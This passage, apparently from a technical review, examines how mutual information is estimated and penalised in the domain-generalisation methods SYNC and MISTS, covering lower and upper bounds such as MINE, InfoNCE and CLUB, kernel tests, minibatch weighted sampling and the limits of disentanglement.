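If each period covers whole days, with most vehicles appearing in daylight, the static loss is lower for daylight than for a less accurate vehicle detector, which is the mistake SYNC is supposed to prevent. But if one period falls by day and the next by night, daylight does no better than a constant, and a feature whose relation to the label reverses does much worse. The static loss is therefore a reasonable way to filter out features whose relation to the label changes quickly. It acts much like a penalty on I(z;D|y) between neighbouring periods, and whether it removes daylight depends on how the recordings are divided into domains.

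According to He and colleagues themselves, SYNC works by preserving the "intra-class compactness" of causal factors. This describes the loss better than conditional mutual information does. With two classes, the best possible similarities are 1 within a class and −1 between classes, which requires all the pictures in a class to have the same features. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves that the standard supervised contrastive loss is also lowest when features collapse in this way, for any number of classes if the features have enough dimensions. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same for a closely related loss.

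After a complete collapse, z_c⁺ and z_t⁺ share only the label, like the earlier face and fashion features that each revealed gender perfectly. The theory requires the opposite, with low unconditional mutual information and high mutual information given the label. The contrastive loss then also counteracts the penalty on I(z_c;z_t), since both codes contain a copy of the label.

SYNC probably stays well short of this extreme, because its contrastive losses have low weights and the codes must also reconstruct the picture. The effect also depends on which networks the losses update. The equations optimise the feature extractors together with the masks. The published algorithm lists the contrastive losses only for the masks, but its last step updates every module with the combined loss. If the contrastive losses update only the masks, they can't collapse the features, and instead select the dimensions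 that best group pictures by class.

Selecting compact features could still work if causes are more compact than background, but this is doubtful in Caltran, where vehicles differ in size, colour, type and position while one sunlit road looks much like another. A good detector could turn the vehicles into one compact feature, but daylight is a compact feature from the start. In the example with outlines and headlights, the two causes are also less alike among positive pictures than they would be by chance, because a positive picture without one must have the other. A loss based on similarity would miss that relation even if it compared features of the same picture. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also uses a contrastive loss to make classes compact, but only after a step that reduces redundant information, to avoid including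 spurious features.

A closer match to the dynamic term would pair z_t and z_c from the same picture, and compare that pair with pairs that combine z_t with z_c from other pictures of the same class and period. The static term is harder to repair because most datasets have no natural pairs across time. Caltran has them, because each of its fixed cameras photographs the same junction repeatedly. But given the label, two pictures from one camera share mainly the junction, so an accurate estimate of the static term might select the background.

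SYNC's average accuracy on Caltran was 72.2%, against 70.3% for LSSAE, but this doesn't show that SYNC stopped using daylight. The attention maps are only indirect evidence, because brightness affects the pixels of both the vehicle and the road. Measuring accuracy on empty roads by day and on vehicles by night would be a more direct test.

### Background with a constant relation to the label

Even an exact version of these terms would miss some spurious factors. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) considers graphs in which one part determines the label and another only correlates with it. It proves that no learning algorithm in its framework can distinguish the two parts if the label probabilities given the correlated part are the same in every training environment. In Caltran, the layout of a busy junction could be such a factor, and so could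 daylight if every period contains the same daily cycle.

One way to get the extra information needed is to divide the data more finely. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* splits each dataset into smaller domains so that adversarial training can also remove factors that vary within the original dataset. In Caltran, a separate domain for each camera and hour would make the layout and daylight nearly constant within each domain. A feature that is constant within a domain can't help distinguish that domain's pictures, but it can still indicate how common vehicles are there. If label frequencies differ between the new domains, removing all domain information would again remove some information about the label.

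Recovering the drift factor is a separate problem, because several combinations of causal features and changing label rules might explain the same data. SYNC learns w_t from past labels, but its theory does not show that the result is the true drift. *TRACE* (2026) studies a more restricted model, in which the changing mechanism is a mixture of a few fixed mechanisms and only their proportions change over time. Under its assumptions, both the hidden causes and the proportions over time can be recovered from the data.

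## How is mutual information estimated when it should be high?

MISTS maximizes the information its codes carry about the input, I(z_c;x) and I(z_t;x), and SYNC maximizes the information its causal features share within a class. Training requires a value for each term and a gradient for increasing it. Both usually come from a lower bound, a quantity whose expected value never exceeds the true mutual information.

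### Why a lower bound

Mutual information that should be high is estimated with a lower bound. If the bound reaches 3 nats, the true value is at least 3 nats, whereas training could raise an upper bound to 3 nats just by making it looser. For the same reason, terms that should be low need upper bounds. A lower bound also simplifies training, because one gradient step can update both the encoder and the network that computes the bound to increase it, without the conflict found in domain-adversarial training. However, a rise in the bound does not prove that the information rose, since the bound may only have become tighter.

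The bound that a domain classifier gives on I(z;D) is a special case of a more general one. For any estimate q(a|b) of the distribution of A given B,

I(A;B) ≥ H(A) + E[ln q(a|b)]

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true p(a|b) to the estimate q(a|b). If A is the photograph x and q is the decoder, E[ln q(a|b)] is the reconstruction term of the ELBO. H(x) is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the networks, so training can increase the bound without knowing it. A sequential autoencoder therefore already maximises a lower bound on I(z_c,z_t;x), which is the sum of the three information terms in MISTS.

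This bound requires a model of every pixel. The estimators below avoid that by training a network to recognise which items belong together.

### Scoring true and shuffled pairs

Mutual information compares the joint distribution p(a,b) with the product p(a)p(b), and samples from both are easy to obtain. A batch of photographs with their own codes comes from the joint distribution. Shuffling the codes among the photographs gives approximate samples from the product. A network called the critic then assigns each pair a score T(a,b). Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which puts these scores into a bound due to Donsker and Varadhan:

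I(A;B) ≥ E_paired[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

Multiplying p(a)p(b) by e^T and dividing by Z = E_shuffled[e^T] gives a new probability distribution. The KL divergence from p(a,b) to this distribution is I(A;B) − E_paired[T] + ln Z. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so I(A;B) is at least E_paired[T] − ln Z. The two are equal when T equals ln [p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))] plus any constant, so the best critic learns the log of the density ratio.

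One training step of MINE takes a batch of true pairs, shuffles one side, and scores both sets with the critic T. It computes the average score of the true pairs minus the log of the average e^T over the shuffled pairs, and adjusts the critic to increase the result. If the term is part of a larger objective, the encoder receives the same gradient. The gradient from a small batch is biased because the expected log of a batch average differs from the log of the full average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average of e^T over recent batches.

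The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm. Since ln Z is never greater than Z/e,

I(A;B) ≥ E_paired[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

The NWJ training step is the same except that it subtracts a plain average, so the gradient is unbiased, but the bound is never tighter than MINE's for the same critic. Suppose two evenly split binary features agree 90% of the time, so their true mutual information is 0.37 nats. A crude critic that scores 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement gives 0.28 nats with MINE's Donsker–Varadhan bound and 0.22 with NWJ. Both bounds reach 0.37 with their best critics.

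### Picking out the right partner

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, proposed a third objective, InfoNCE, which turns estimation into a multiple-choice problem. For each code in a batch of K, the critic scores the photograph it came from and the K − 1 others. With codes a_i and photographs b_j, the bound is

I(A;B) ≥ E{ (1/K) Σ_i ln [ e^T(a_i,b_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^T(a_i,b_j)) ] }

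This equals ln K minus the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks the right photograph. A training step computes all K² scores, converts each code's scores into probabilities over the candidates, and reduces the loss. Codes paired with the wrong photographs in the batch replace the shuffled pairs.

The InfoNCE loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidates. The limit is 3.2 nats for 24 candidates and 4.2 for 64. A code that identifies every photograph in Portraits carries 10.5 nats, and an InfoNCE estimate would need at least 37,921 candidates to reach that value.

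The ln K cap also affects training. The gradient shrinks as the right photograph's probability approaches one, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) argues that InfoNCE fails in small-batch training. An encoder might reach the cap using whatever details most easily tell 64 photographs apart, such as brightness and framing, and adding face shape would then barely improve the objective. The cap remains even when the best critic is known, as it is for I(z;x), where the encoder's own density q(z|x) can replace e^T.

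For SYNC the cap is less of a problem. He and colleagues chose a contrastive loss because an exact estimate of their conditional terms could be very expensive. The features of a similar pair share only the label, which carries at most 0.69 nats for a two-class dataset such as Portraits and 2.3 nats for rotated digits. Both are below the cap for 24 candidates. (The loss also takes its dissimilar pictures only from other classes, so it isn't exactly the InfoNCE bound.)

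InfoNCE can also be too low when the true value is below the cap. Suppose A and B both reveal which of four equally common hairstyles a student has, and share nothing else. The true value is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. About a quarter of the wrong candidates have the same hairstyle as the true partner, so no critic can distinguish them from it. Even the best critic therefore gives an estimate of only 0.92 nats with four candidates and 1.36 with 64.

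*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) states that the estimate stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates. This is correct whenever A and B are dependent, but the paper's formula for the shortfall appears to be wrong. In the hairstyle example, the formula would limit the four-candidate estimate to 0.83 nats, but direct calculation gives 0.92.

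### The cost of avoiding the cap

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that when mutual information is large, the existing lower bounds have either high bias (InfoNCE) or high variance (MINE and NWJ). They proposed a family of bounds that trades off bias and variance.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved how fast the variance grows. With the best possible critic and n shuffled pairs,

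Var(NWJ estimate) ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

where I is the true mutual information. The same limit applies to MINE when n is large. For 64 shuffled pairs, the variance of NWJ is at least 0.1 when the true value is 2 nats, 6.3 at 6 nats and 344 at 10 nats. The last figure means a standard deviation of more than 18 nats in an estimate of 10.

When mutual information is high, rare pairs make batch averages of the density ratio unreliable. Suppose a code identifies one of 22,026 equally likely photographs, which makes the mutual information 10 nats. The density ratio is 22,026 for a matching code and photograph and zero for any other pair, so its average over independently drawn pairs is exactly 1. But only about one in 344 batches of 64 independently drawn pairs contains a match, so the batch average is almost always zero and occasionally about 344.

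Song and Ermon also measured the errors on Gaussian data with 20 coordinates on each side and a batch size of 64. When the true mutual information is 10 nats, each coordinate has a correlation of about 0.8 with its partner. The table shows the size of the bias, followed by the variance.

| Estimator | True value 2 nats | True value 6 nats | True value 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.25; 0.04 | 2.31; 0.02 | 5.89; 0.00 |
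| NWJ | 0.12; 0.06 | 0.75; 1.36 | 2.97; 99.0 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.15; 0.05 | 0.32; 0.20 | 0.03; 0.34 |
| Flow models | 0.11; 0.05 | 0.15; 0.13 | 0.17; 0.19 |

At 10 nats, InfoNCE gives an estimate of about 4.1, just under its cap. (The variance of 99.0 for NWJ is only a rough guide, because the paper also reports a mean squared error of 28.4 for the same case, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance.)

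SMILE, Song and Ermon's estimator, limits e^T to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ in the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, so a rare pair can no longer dominate the average. The estimate is more stable but is no longer a lower bound. The flow models use invertible networks to learn the densities of A, B and the pair separately, and they suit Gaussian data especially well. When Song and Ermon cubed one of the variables, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the bias at 10 nats rose to 3.55 for the flow models and 2.16 for SMILE.

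The true mutual information was unknown for images, so the tests on them checked whether the estimates were consistent. One test estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows, then between a pair of independent images and the top rows of both. The second value should be twice the first. For all the critic-based estimators, the two were nearly equal except when very few rows were visible. InfoNCE would behave this way if a single image already reaches the cap. An estimator based on variational autoencoders passed this test almost perfectly but failed a simpler one, because it gave nonzero estimates for independent variables.

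### How much can a sample guarantee?

A better bound cannot fully solve the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With at least 50 samples, the method's output is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. For a sample the size of Portraits, that limit is 26 nats, and doubling the sample raises it by only 1.4 nats.

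The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, so their mutual information equals the entropy of A, and suppose all N samples are different. The source might have unlimited variety, but a source with only 100N² equally likely values would also produce N different samples more than 99% of the time. The entropy of that smaller source is ln(100N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.6, so a method that reported much more from N different samples would often be wrong about it.

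A related argument shows that N samples from a distribution q cannot guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound above ln N on the KL divergence from a known distribution p to q. The argument replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence from p to this mixture is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing no draw from p, which would make them indistinguishable from samples from q. A high-confidence lower bound computed from samples of q must therefore also hold for the mixture.

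These results contradict a theorem in which Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially with the range of the critic's scores, T. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of an inequality for bounded variables. The proof used the range of T where it needed the range of e^T, which is exponentially larger. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later gave error bounds for MINE that also account for the limited size of the network.

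An estimate can exceed the logarithmic limit if it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound or if the estimator assumes more about the data. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one model to A and another to A given B, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. If both models fit well, the difference can be close to the true mutual information even when that is large.

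### Diffusion and flow estimators

Several recent estimators also give up the guarantee. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, describe a group based on diffusion, which gradually adds noise to both the true pairs and the shuffled pairs. At each noise level, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density and points towards more probable data. For MINDE, one of these estimators, the mutual information is approximately

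I(A;B) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖s_paired − s_shuffled‖² dt

where g(t) sets how fast noise enters at time t and the expectation is over noisy true pairs. If A and B are independent, the two scores are identical and the integral is zero. The formula averages squared differences and not exponentials, so it has neither the ln K cap nor the same sensitivity to rare pairs. But errors in the learned scores can make the estimate too high or too low.

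*FMMI* (2025) estimates mutual information with a flow, which moves points continuously to turn the distribution of shuffled pairs into that of true pairs. Mutual information is the entropy of the shuffled pairs minus the entropy of the true pairs, and the amount by which the flow compresses space gives this difference. For example, if the shuffled pairs are spread evenly over a region and the true pairs are spread evenly over a tenth of it, the mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

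*InfoBridge* (2025), another diffusion-based estimator, was tested on high mutual information using tests that Czyż and colleagues introduced in 2023. The true values were 10, 20, 40 and 80, in 20 to 160 dimensions, with 100,000 training samples. InfoBridge gave the most accurate estimates, while MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the high values. McAllester and Stratos's limit for 100,000 samples is 28 nats, so no guaranteed lower bound could have come near 80. InfoBridge presumably succeeds because these distributions are regular enough for its network to learn, but the codes of a trained encoder may not be.

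*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) first tested estimators with effectively unlimited data, to rule out overfitting. In one test on ten-dimensional data, every estimator underestimated the mutual information. The harder tests embedded ten hidden variables in 500 dimensions, using either a linear map or a fixed nonlinear network. Such an embedding preserves the true mutual information only if it is invertible, and according to the paper, the nonlinear network comes closer to being invertible in high dimensions.

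Foresti and colleagues built two families of tests. One starts with a known dependence and then transforms each variable separately to make its distribution more complicated. The other starts with real images, such as handwritten digits, and controls how they are paired. If two images share only their class, for instance, their mutual information is the entropy of the class. They compared nearest-neighbour methods, critic-based bounds and MINDE, and each group did best in some settings. They conclude that there is "no universal winner", contrary to the common assumption that estimators requiring more compute are always better.

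One difficulty they identify is that mutual information is sensitive to small amounts of noise. Suppose A is standard normal and B is A plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Their mutual information is ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²), which is 2.3 nats for σ = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for σ = 0.01. The two cases would look almost the same on a plot, but the mutual information is twice as high in the second. An encoder could likewise raise I(z;x) by reducing the noise in a coordinate, without recording anything new that would help classify the photograph.

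The compute these estimators need also limits their use in training. InfoBridge trained for 200 epochs on fixed data, whereas the codes in MISTS and SYNC change with every update. Diffusion and flow estimators therefore seem better suited to checking a finished model than to guiding the encoder at each update.

### Do better estimates give better features?

Training uses the gradient of an estimate, so its value need not be accurate. Song and Ermon note that an estimate that is always wrong by the same factor could still be useful. A loose bound might even be preferable if the features that raise it most easily are also useful for classification.

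Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues found in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) that maximising tighter bounds can produce worse representations. This can happen because scrambling a photograph invertibly leaves the mutual information unchanged, but a linear classifier may be unable to use the result. Tschannen and colleagues attribute much of these methods' success to the design of the encoder and the critic. They also propose that the methods succeed by learning useful distances between examples. This explanation fits SYNC's contrastive loss, which groups pictures by class.

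Ryu and colleagues tested the link more directly by correcting InfoNCE, which learns the density ratio only up to an unknown factor. Their version, InfoNCE-anchor, fixes that factor by adding the option that none of the candidates is the right partner. Averaging the log of the learned ratio over true pairs then gives an estimate that can exceed ln K. With a batch size of 64 and true values from 2 to 10 bits (1.4 to 6.9 nats), its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other estimators on Gaussian data, digit images and text embeddings.

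Correcting InfoNCE did not improve the features. Ryu and colleagues trained an image network without labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. Accuracy was 65.98% with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the corrected version. This is only one network and one dataset, but it suggests that replacing the estimator in a method like MISTS would not by itself make the codes more useful.

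Another of their experiments had a clearer use for better estimates, because it predicted whether two proteins interact from the estimated density ratio itself. For ligands and receptors, the corrected version ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a version with a single candidate. For kinases and their targets, the figures were 80% and 77%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

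## How is mutual information estimated when it should be low?

MISTS and SYNC both penalize I(z_c;z_t), the mutual information between the invariant and dynamic codes. Lower bounds such as MINE and InfoNCE are a poor basis for this penalty because a lower bound can fall by becoming looser, even if the mutual information stays the same. When the bound is zero, the codes may still share any amount of information.

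### A lower bound can fall while the dependence remains

The two binary features in the MINE example agree 90% of the time and share 0.37 nats. A critic that scores 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement gives a bound of 0.28 nats. If the encoder reverses the sign of one feature, the two agree only 10% of the time, but they still share 0.37 nats because each predicts the other as well as before. With the same critic, the bound drops to −0.52 nats. If the critic then retrains, the bound can return to 0.37 nats, and the encoder can lower it by reversing the sign again. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely without removing any dependence.

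An estimate can also be too low because the critic has too little data. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a study of models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions, compares MINE with an estimate that sorts each coordinate into 16 bins. For one quantity, the binned estimate was positive in all 48 settings where MINE's value was indistinguishable from small-sample noise. For another, a binned estimate was 24 to 130 times MINE's. This isn't conclusive, because binning tends to overestimate mutual information in small samples. The paper corrects for some of that bias, but it also replaces negative values with zero. Still, a MINE value near zero is weak evidence of independence.

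Foresti and colleagues found that every estimator they tested levelled off when the true mutual information was high, even on Gaussian data, and most clearly in low dimensions. A penalty based on such an estimate may therefore have its weakest gradient when the codes share the most information.

### Training the encoder against a critic

*Learning Generalizable Features Across Domains by Disentangling Representations* (Meng, Rueckert and Kainz, 2020) uses a MINE critic to estimate the mutual information between category features and domain features, and minimises that estimate. In its network, MIDNet, one encoder extracts the category features and another extracts the domain features. A decoder reconstructs the image from both, while the classifier receives only the category features. MIDNet has to classify target-domain images in categories for which it has seen only source-domain examples.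 The paper tests it on handwritten digits and on fetal ultrasound images from different devices.

The aim is

min over encoders, max over critics: E_paired[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

The maximisation raises the bound to the true mutual information, and the minimisation then lowers the true value. If the critic were perfect at every step, reversing the sign of a feature would not reduce the penalty. Meng and colleagues approximate this by alternating between updates to the critic and updates to the other networks, so the critic can lag behind the encoders, and the penalty is too small whenever it does. Their penalty has the same two-player structure as domain-adversarial training, although they describe adversarial objectives as difficult and unstable to optimise.

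Their equations also contain a sign that doesn't fit the stated aim. They define the loss L_MI as minus the MINE estimate, which is right for updating the critic, but then add it to the loss that the encoders minimise. With a positive weight, an implementation that followed the equations literally would train the encoders to share more information. This is probably a notation slip, since the text clearly describes minimising mutual information.

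MIDNet also has a term that pulls together the category features of the same class from the two domains. Meng and colleagues added it because separating category features from domain features does not by itself align the categories across domains.

A discriminator is another kind of adversarial critic, which learns to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. If d is its probability that a pair is true, then ln [d/(1 − d)] estimates the log density ratio. Averaging this over true pairs estimates mutual information but doesn't give a bound. When features are independent, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every pair, but a discriminator that has learned nothing does the same. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE uses a discriminator to penalize dependence among all the coordinates of a code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that this requires an extra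 network with its own optimization loop, and report that their alternative, described below, does better where the discriminator is hard to train.

### CLUB, an upper bound with a condition

An upper bound avoids the basic problem, because driving it to zero forces the mutual information to zero as well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed

I_CLUB(A;B) = E_paired[ln p(b|a)] − E_shuffled[ln p(b|a)]

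The upper bound from Cheng and colleagues measures how much more probable B is given the A it is paired with than given a randomly drawn A. They prove that it is never below I(A;B) and equals it only when A and B are independent. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap is KL(p(a)p(b) ‖ p(a,b)), the same divergence as mutual information but with the two distributions swapped.

CLUB can be much larger than the true mutual information. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.5, CLUB is 0.33 nats and the true value is 0.14. At 0.9, CLUB is 4.26 nats and the true value is 0.83. This looseness may be tolerable in a penalty, since the gradient is strong when the dependence is strong.

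The guarantee requires the true p(b|a). The encoder supplies it for I(z;x), but nobody has a formula for the distribution of z_t given z_c. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a network q(b|a) to predict one variable from the other, and put it in place of p(b|a). With q(a,b) = p(a)q(b|a), the result is exactly

I(A;B) + KL(p(a)p(b) ‖ q(a,b)) − KL(p(a,b) ‖ q(a,b))

Cheng and colleagues prove that this is still an upper bound if the fitted model is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the product p(a)p(b). Otherwise, the result is too low by at most the last term, which measures how badly the network fits.

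A poor fit can make CLUB miss the dependence completely. In the earlier example where B = A² and the correlation is zero, a network limited to a Gaussian with a linear mean and fixed variance learns the same prediction of B for every A. The two averages in the formula are then equal and the estimate is zero, although the mutual information between A and B is 0.64 nats. A penalty on correlation would also miss this dependence.

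The fitted network can also become outdated when the encoder changes. In the binary-feature example, a q(b|a) that correctly assigns 90% probability to agreement gives a CLUB estimate of 0.88 nats. If the encoder then reverses the sign of one feature, the same network gives −0.88. CLUB therefore still needs alternating updates to the encoder and the fitted network, though the fitted network is trained on an ordinary prediction task.

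Poole and colleagues described another upper bound, which replaces p(b) with the average of p(b|a_j) over the other items in the batch. Cheng and colleagues found that a version with a fitted network estimated mutual information better than earlier lower bounds in simulations, but was numerically unstable in practical minimisation problems. Precise codes could explain the instability. Suppose each photograph's code is a single number with standard deviation 0.1, and the nearest code of another photograph is 1 away. The code then has almost no probability given any of the other photographs, and the log-ratio is more than 50 nats on average.

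### Testing independence with kernels

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, needs no trained critic. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that MMD-LSAE uses, between the true pairs and the shuffled pairs. With a kernel k for A and a kernel l for B,

HSIC = E[k(a,a′) l(b,b′)] − 2E[k(a,a′) l(b,b″)] + E[k(a,a′)] E[l(b,b′)]

where (a,b) and (a′,b′) are independent true pairs and b″ comes from a third. HSIC is large when items with similar values of A also tend to have similar values of B. With Gaussian kernels, its exact value is zero only if A and B are independent, so it also detects nonlinear dependence such as B = A².

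However, HSIC depends on the scale of the features and doesn't measure information. If the two binary features take the values 1 and −1, and both kernels are exp(−(difference)²/2), then HSIC is 0.12. Dividing both features by ten reduces it to about 0.00006, while the mutual information stays at 0.37 nats. An encoder could therefore lower an HSIC penalty by shrinking its codes. In a variational autoencoder, the KL terms counteract this by keeping the codes close to priors with a fixed or learned spread.

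The kernel's width is also hard to choose. For two independent 32-dimensional codes with standard normal coordinates, the kernel above averages 3⁻¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Nearly all pairs of different points in a batch then have kernel values close to zero, so HSIC gives little information about how the two codes are related. A wider kernel helps, but it can miss dependence in fine details.

### Minibatch weighted sampling

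SYNC uses a method that also avoids a second trained network. It writes the penalty as a combination of entropies:

I(z_c;z_t) = H(z_c) + H(z_t) − H(z_c,z_t)

Each entropy is minus the average log-density of the aggregate posterior, q(z), which depends on all N items in the dataset, while a training step sees only M of them. Chen and colleagues explain that averaging over a random batch tends to underestimate q(z). A code usually has high density only under the item that produced it, and a random batch is likely to miss that item. Minibatch weighted sampling, their solution, always includes it:

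E[ln q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σ_i ln [ (1/(NM)) Σ_j q(z_i|x_j) ]

Here z_i is a code sampled for item x_i, and j runs over the whole batch, including i. *S3VAE* (2020), a method for separating static from dynamic features in sequences, estimates the joint entropy by using the product q(z_c|x)q(z_t|x) in the same formula. SYNC's encoders also treat the two codes as independent given the input, so the same product applies.

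In their appendix, He and colleagues call the estimator biased but easy to use, with no extra settings to tune. Chen and colleagues show that its expected value is below the true E[ln q(z)], which makes each entropy estimate too high. The penalty adds two of these entropies and subtracts a third, so it isn't obvious how the errors combine.

A short derivation shows the combined effect. Let c_ij be the density of item i's invariant code under item j's encoder output, divided by its density under item i's own. Define t_ij in the same way for the dynamic code. Both ratios are 1 when j = i, and close to 0 when the encoder's outputs for the two items do not overlap. Substituting the three entropy estimates gives

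Estimate = ln N + (1/M) Σ_i ln [ M Σ_j c_ij t_ij / (Σ_j c_ij · Σ_j t_ij) ]

The second term is the information that the two codes share if the batch is treated as the entire dataset. On average, it lies between 0 and ln M. The first term is a constant, so the dataset size N does not affect the gradient. As written, the formula gives about ln N even for codes that carry no information, so anyone interpreting its value would have to subtract that constant first.

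### When the encoder's outputs do not overlap

If the codes are so precise that no item's code is plausible for any other item in the batch, only the terms with j = i survive. Every sum then equals 1, and the estimate is

ln N + ln M = ln(NM)

With N = 1,000 and M = 48, SYNC's batch size on rotated digits, this is 10.8 nats. The codes no longer appear in the expression, so its gradient with respect to the encoders is zero and the penalty has no effect on training, whatever its weight.

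The next table applies the formula to photographs with these values of M and N. Face and hairstyle are independent. The coarse codes record only which of two equally common types a photograph has, and the batch contains every combination equally often. The precise codes differ between any two photographs. All quantities are in nats.

| What the codes record | True shared information | Estimate | Estimate minus ln N |
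|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Face type in z_c, hair type in z_t | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Face type in both | 0.69 | 7.6 | 0.69 |
| Precise face in z_c, precise hair in z_t | 0 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Precise face in both | High | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The estimate is correct for coarse codes, apart from the constant, but for precise codes it has the same value whether the two codes are perfectly separated or one is a complete copy of the other.

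Computing q(z) exactly over all N items would not solve this. Among 1,000 photographs with 1,000 different faces and 1,000 different hairstyles, each face occurs with only one hairstyle, so each identifies the other. The exact calculation therefore gives ln N, or 6.9 nats, in both of the last two rows. To find that face and hair are independent in general, an estimator has to account for similarity between faces, which densities that do not overlap don't capture.

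If only z_t is precise, the penalty still has some gradient, but it discourages z_c from carrying any information about its input, including information unrelated to z_t. This is because the estimate becomes ln(NM) minus the average of ln Σ_j c_ij, which falls as the outputs for z_c overlap more.

### How precise are the codes likely to be?

The usable range of the estimate is ln M for a batch of size M, or 3.9 nats for a batch of 48. On rotated digits, digit identity alone takes up 2.3 nats, which leaves 1.6 for slant, thickness and everything else the decoder needs. On Portraits, SYNC uses a batch size of 24, so the range is 3.2 nats. The range grows only logarithmically with batch size, so 10 nats would require a batch of about 22,000, the same as for InfoNCE.

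Codes also overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each coordinate of a code has variance 1 across the dataset, and the encoder's standard deviation is 0.5, which is fairly noisy. With one coordinate, ln c_ij averages −3 between two random items, and many pairs overlap. With 32 independent coordinates, the size of SYNC's codes on most datasets, the average is −96, and there is practically no overlap. A real encoder may leave many coordinates almost unused, which would increase the overlap.

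This may be why the same sampling method worked well for Chen and colleagues. They penalize total correlation, which compares the distribution of the whole code with the product of the distributions of its individual coordinates. Individual coordinates can overlap even when whole codes do not, so the penalty still has a gradient. On images of two-dimensional shapes and synthetic faces, increasing the penalty's weight improved their measure of disentanglement. That result doesn't directly apply to SYNC, which compares two blocks of up to 32 coordinates each.

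*A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) proposes a better weighting, which gives an item's own term its correct weight of 1/N and divides the rest equally among the other M − 1 items in the batch. The estimate is then zero for codes that contain no information and ln N for codes that don't overlap, as in the exact calculation. With M = 48 and N = 1,000, the usable range grows from 3.9 to 6.9 nats. The gradient still vanishes once the codes stop overlapping, but later.

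It is less clear how far the problem affects MISTS, because Xie and colleagues do not name an estimator for their three information terms in the preprint. If they used minibatch weighted sampling for all three, each term would equal ln(NM) when neither code overlaps. MISTS weights the terms equally, so the two rewards minus the penalty would also equal ln(NM), and none of the terms would influence the encoders.

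He et al. plot SYNC's mutual-information estimate over training on rotated digits and on Circle, a synthetic dataset. It falls on both, which is some evidence that the penalty wasn't constant throughout training. The penalty could still have no effect on some batches or datasets. One could check this directly by recording what share of each sum over j comes from the item's own term. If that share is close to 100% for both codes, the penalty is contributing nothing, and adding noise to the codes before estimating their mutual information might restore a gradient.

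## Does low mutual information prove that the features have been separated?

Even if the true value of I(z_c;z_t) were zero, this would show only that neither code helps predict the other, not that z_c holds the invariant features and z_t the dynamic ones. Codes that mix the two kinds of feature can also have zero mutual information, as can codes that contain no information. The correct separation may even have nonzero mutual information, because two features that both predict the label usually share information.

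### Independent codes can both be mixtures

Let c be an invariant feature and t a dynamic one, both standard normal and independent of each other. An encoder could store them directly, or it could store

z_c = (c + t)/√2,  z_t = (c − t)/√2

The covariance of these two codes is half the variance of c minus half the variance of t, which is zero. The codes are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent and I(z_c;z_t) = 0. But each code is half invariant and half dynamic, and has 0.35 nats of mutual information with each of c and t. The decoder can recover c by adding the codes and dividing by √2, so reconstruction is as good as before. Both codes are still standard normal, so they match a standard normal prior as well as before.

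*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem goes beyond Gaussians. For any code z with at least two independent continuous coordinates, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. One such function converts each coordinate to a standard normal, rotates the result and converts back. Both codes produce the same distribution of inputs, so a method that uses only the inputs can't identify the right one. Separation without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

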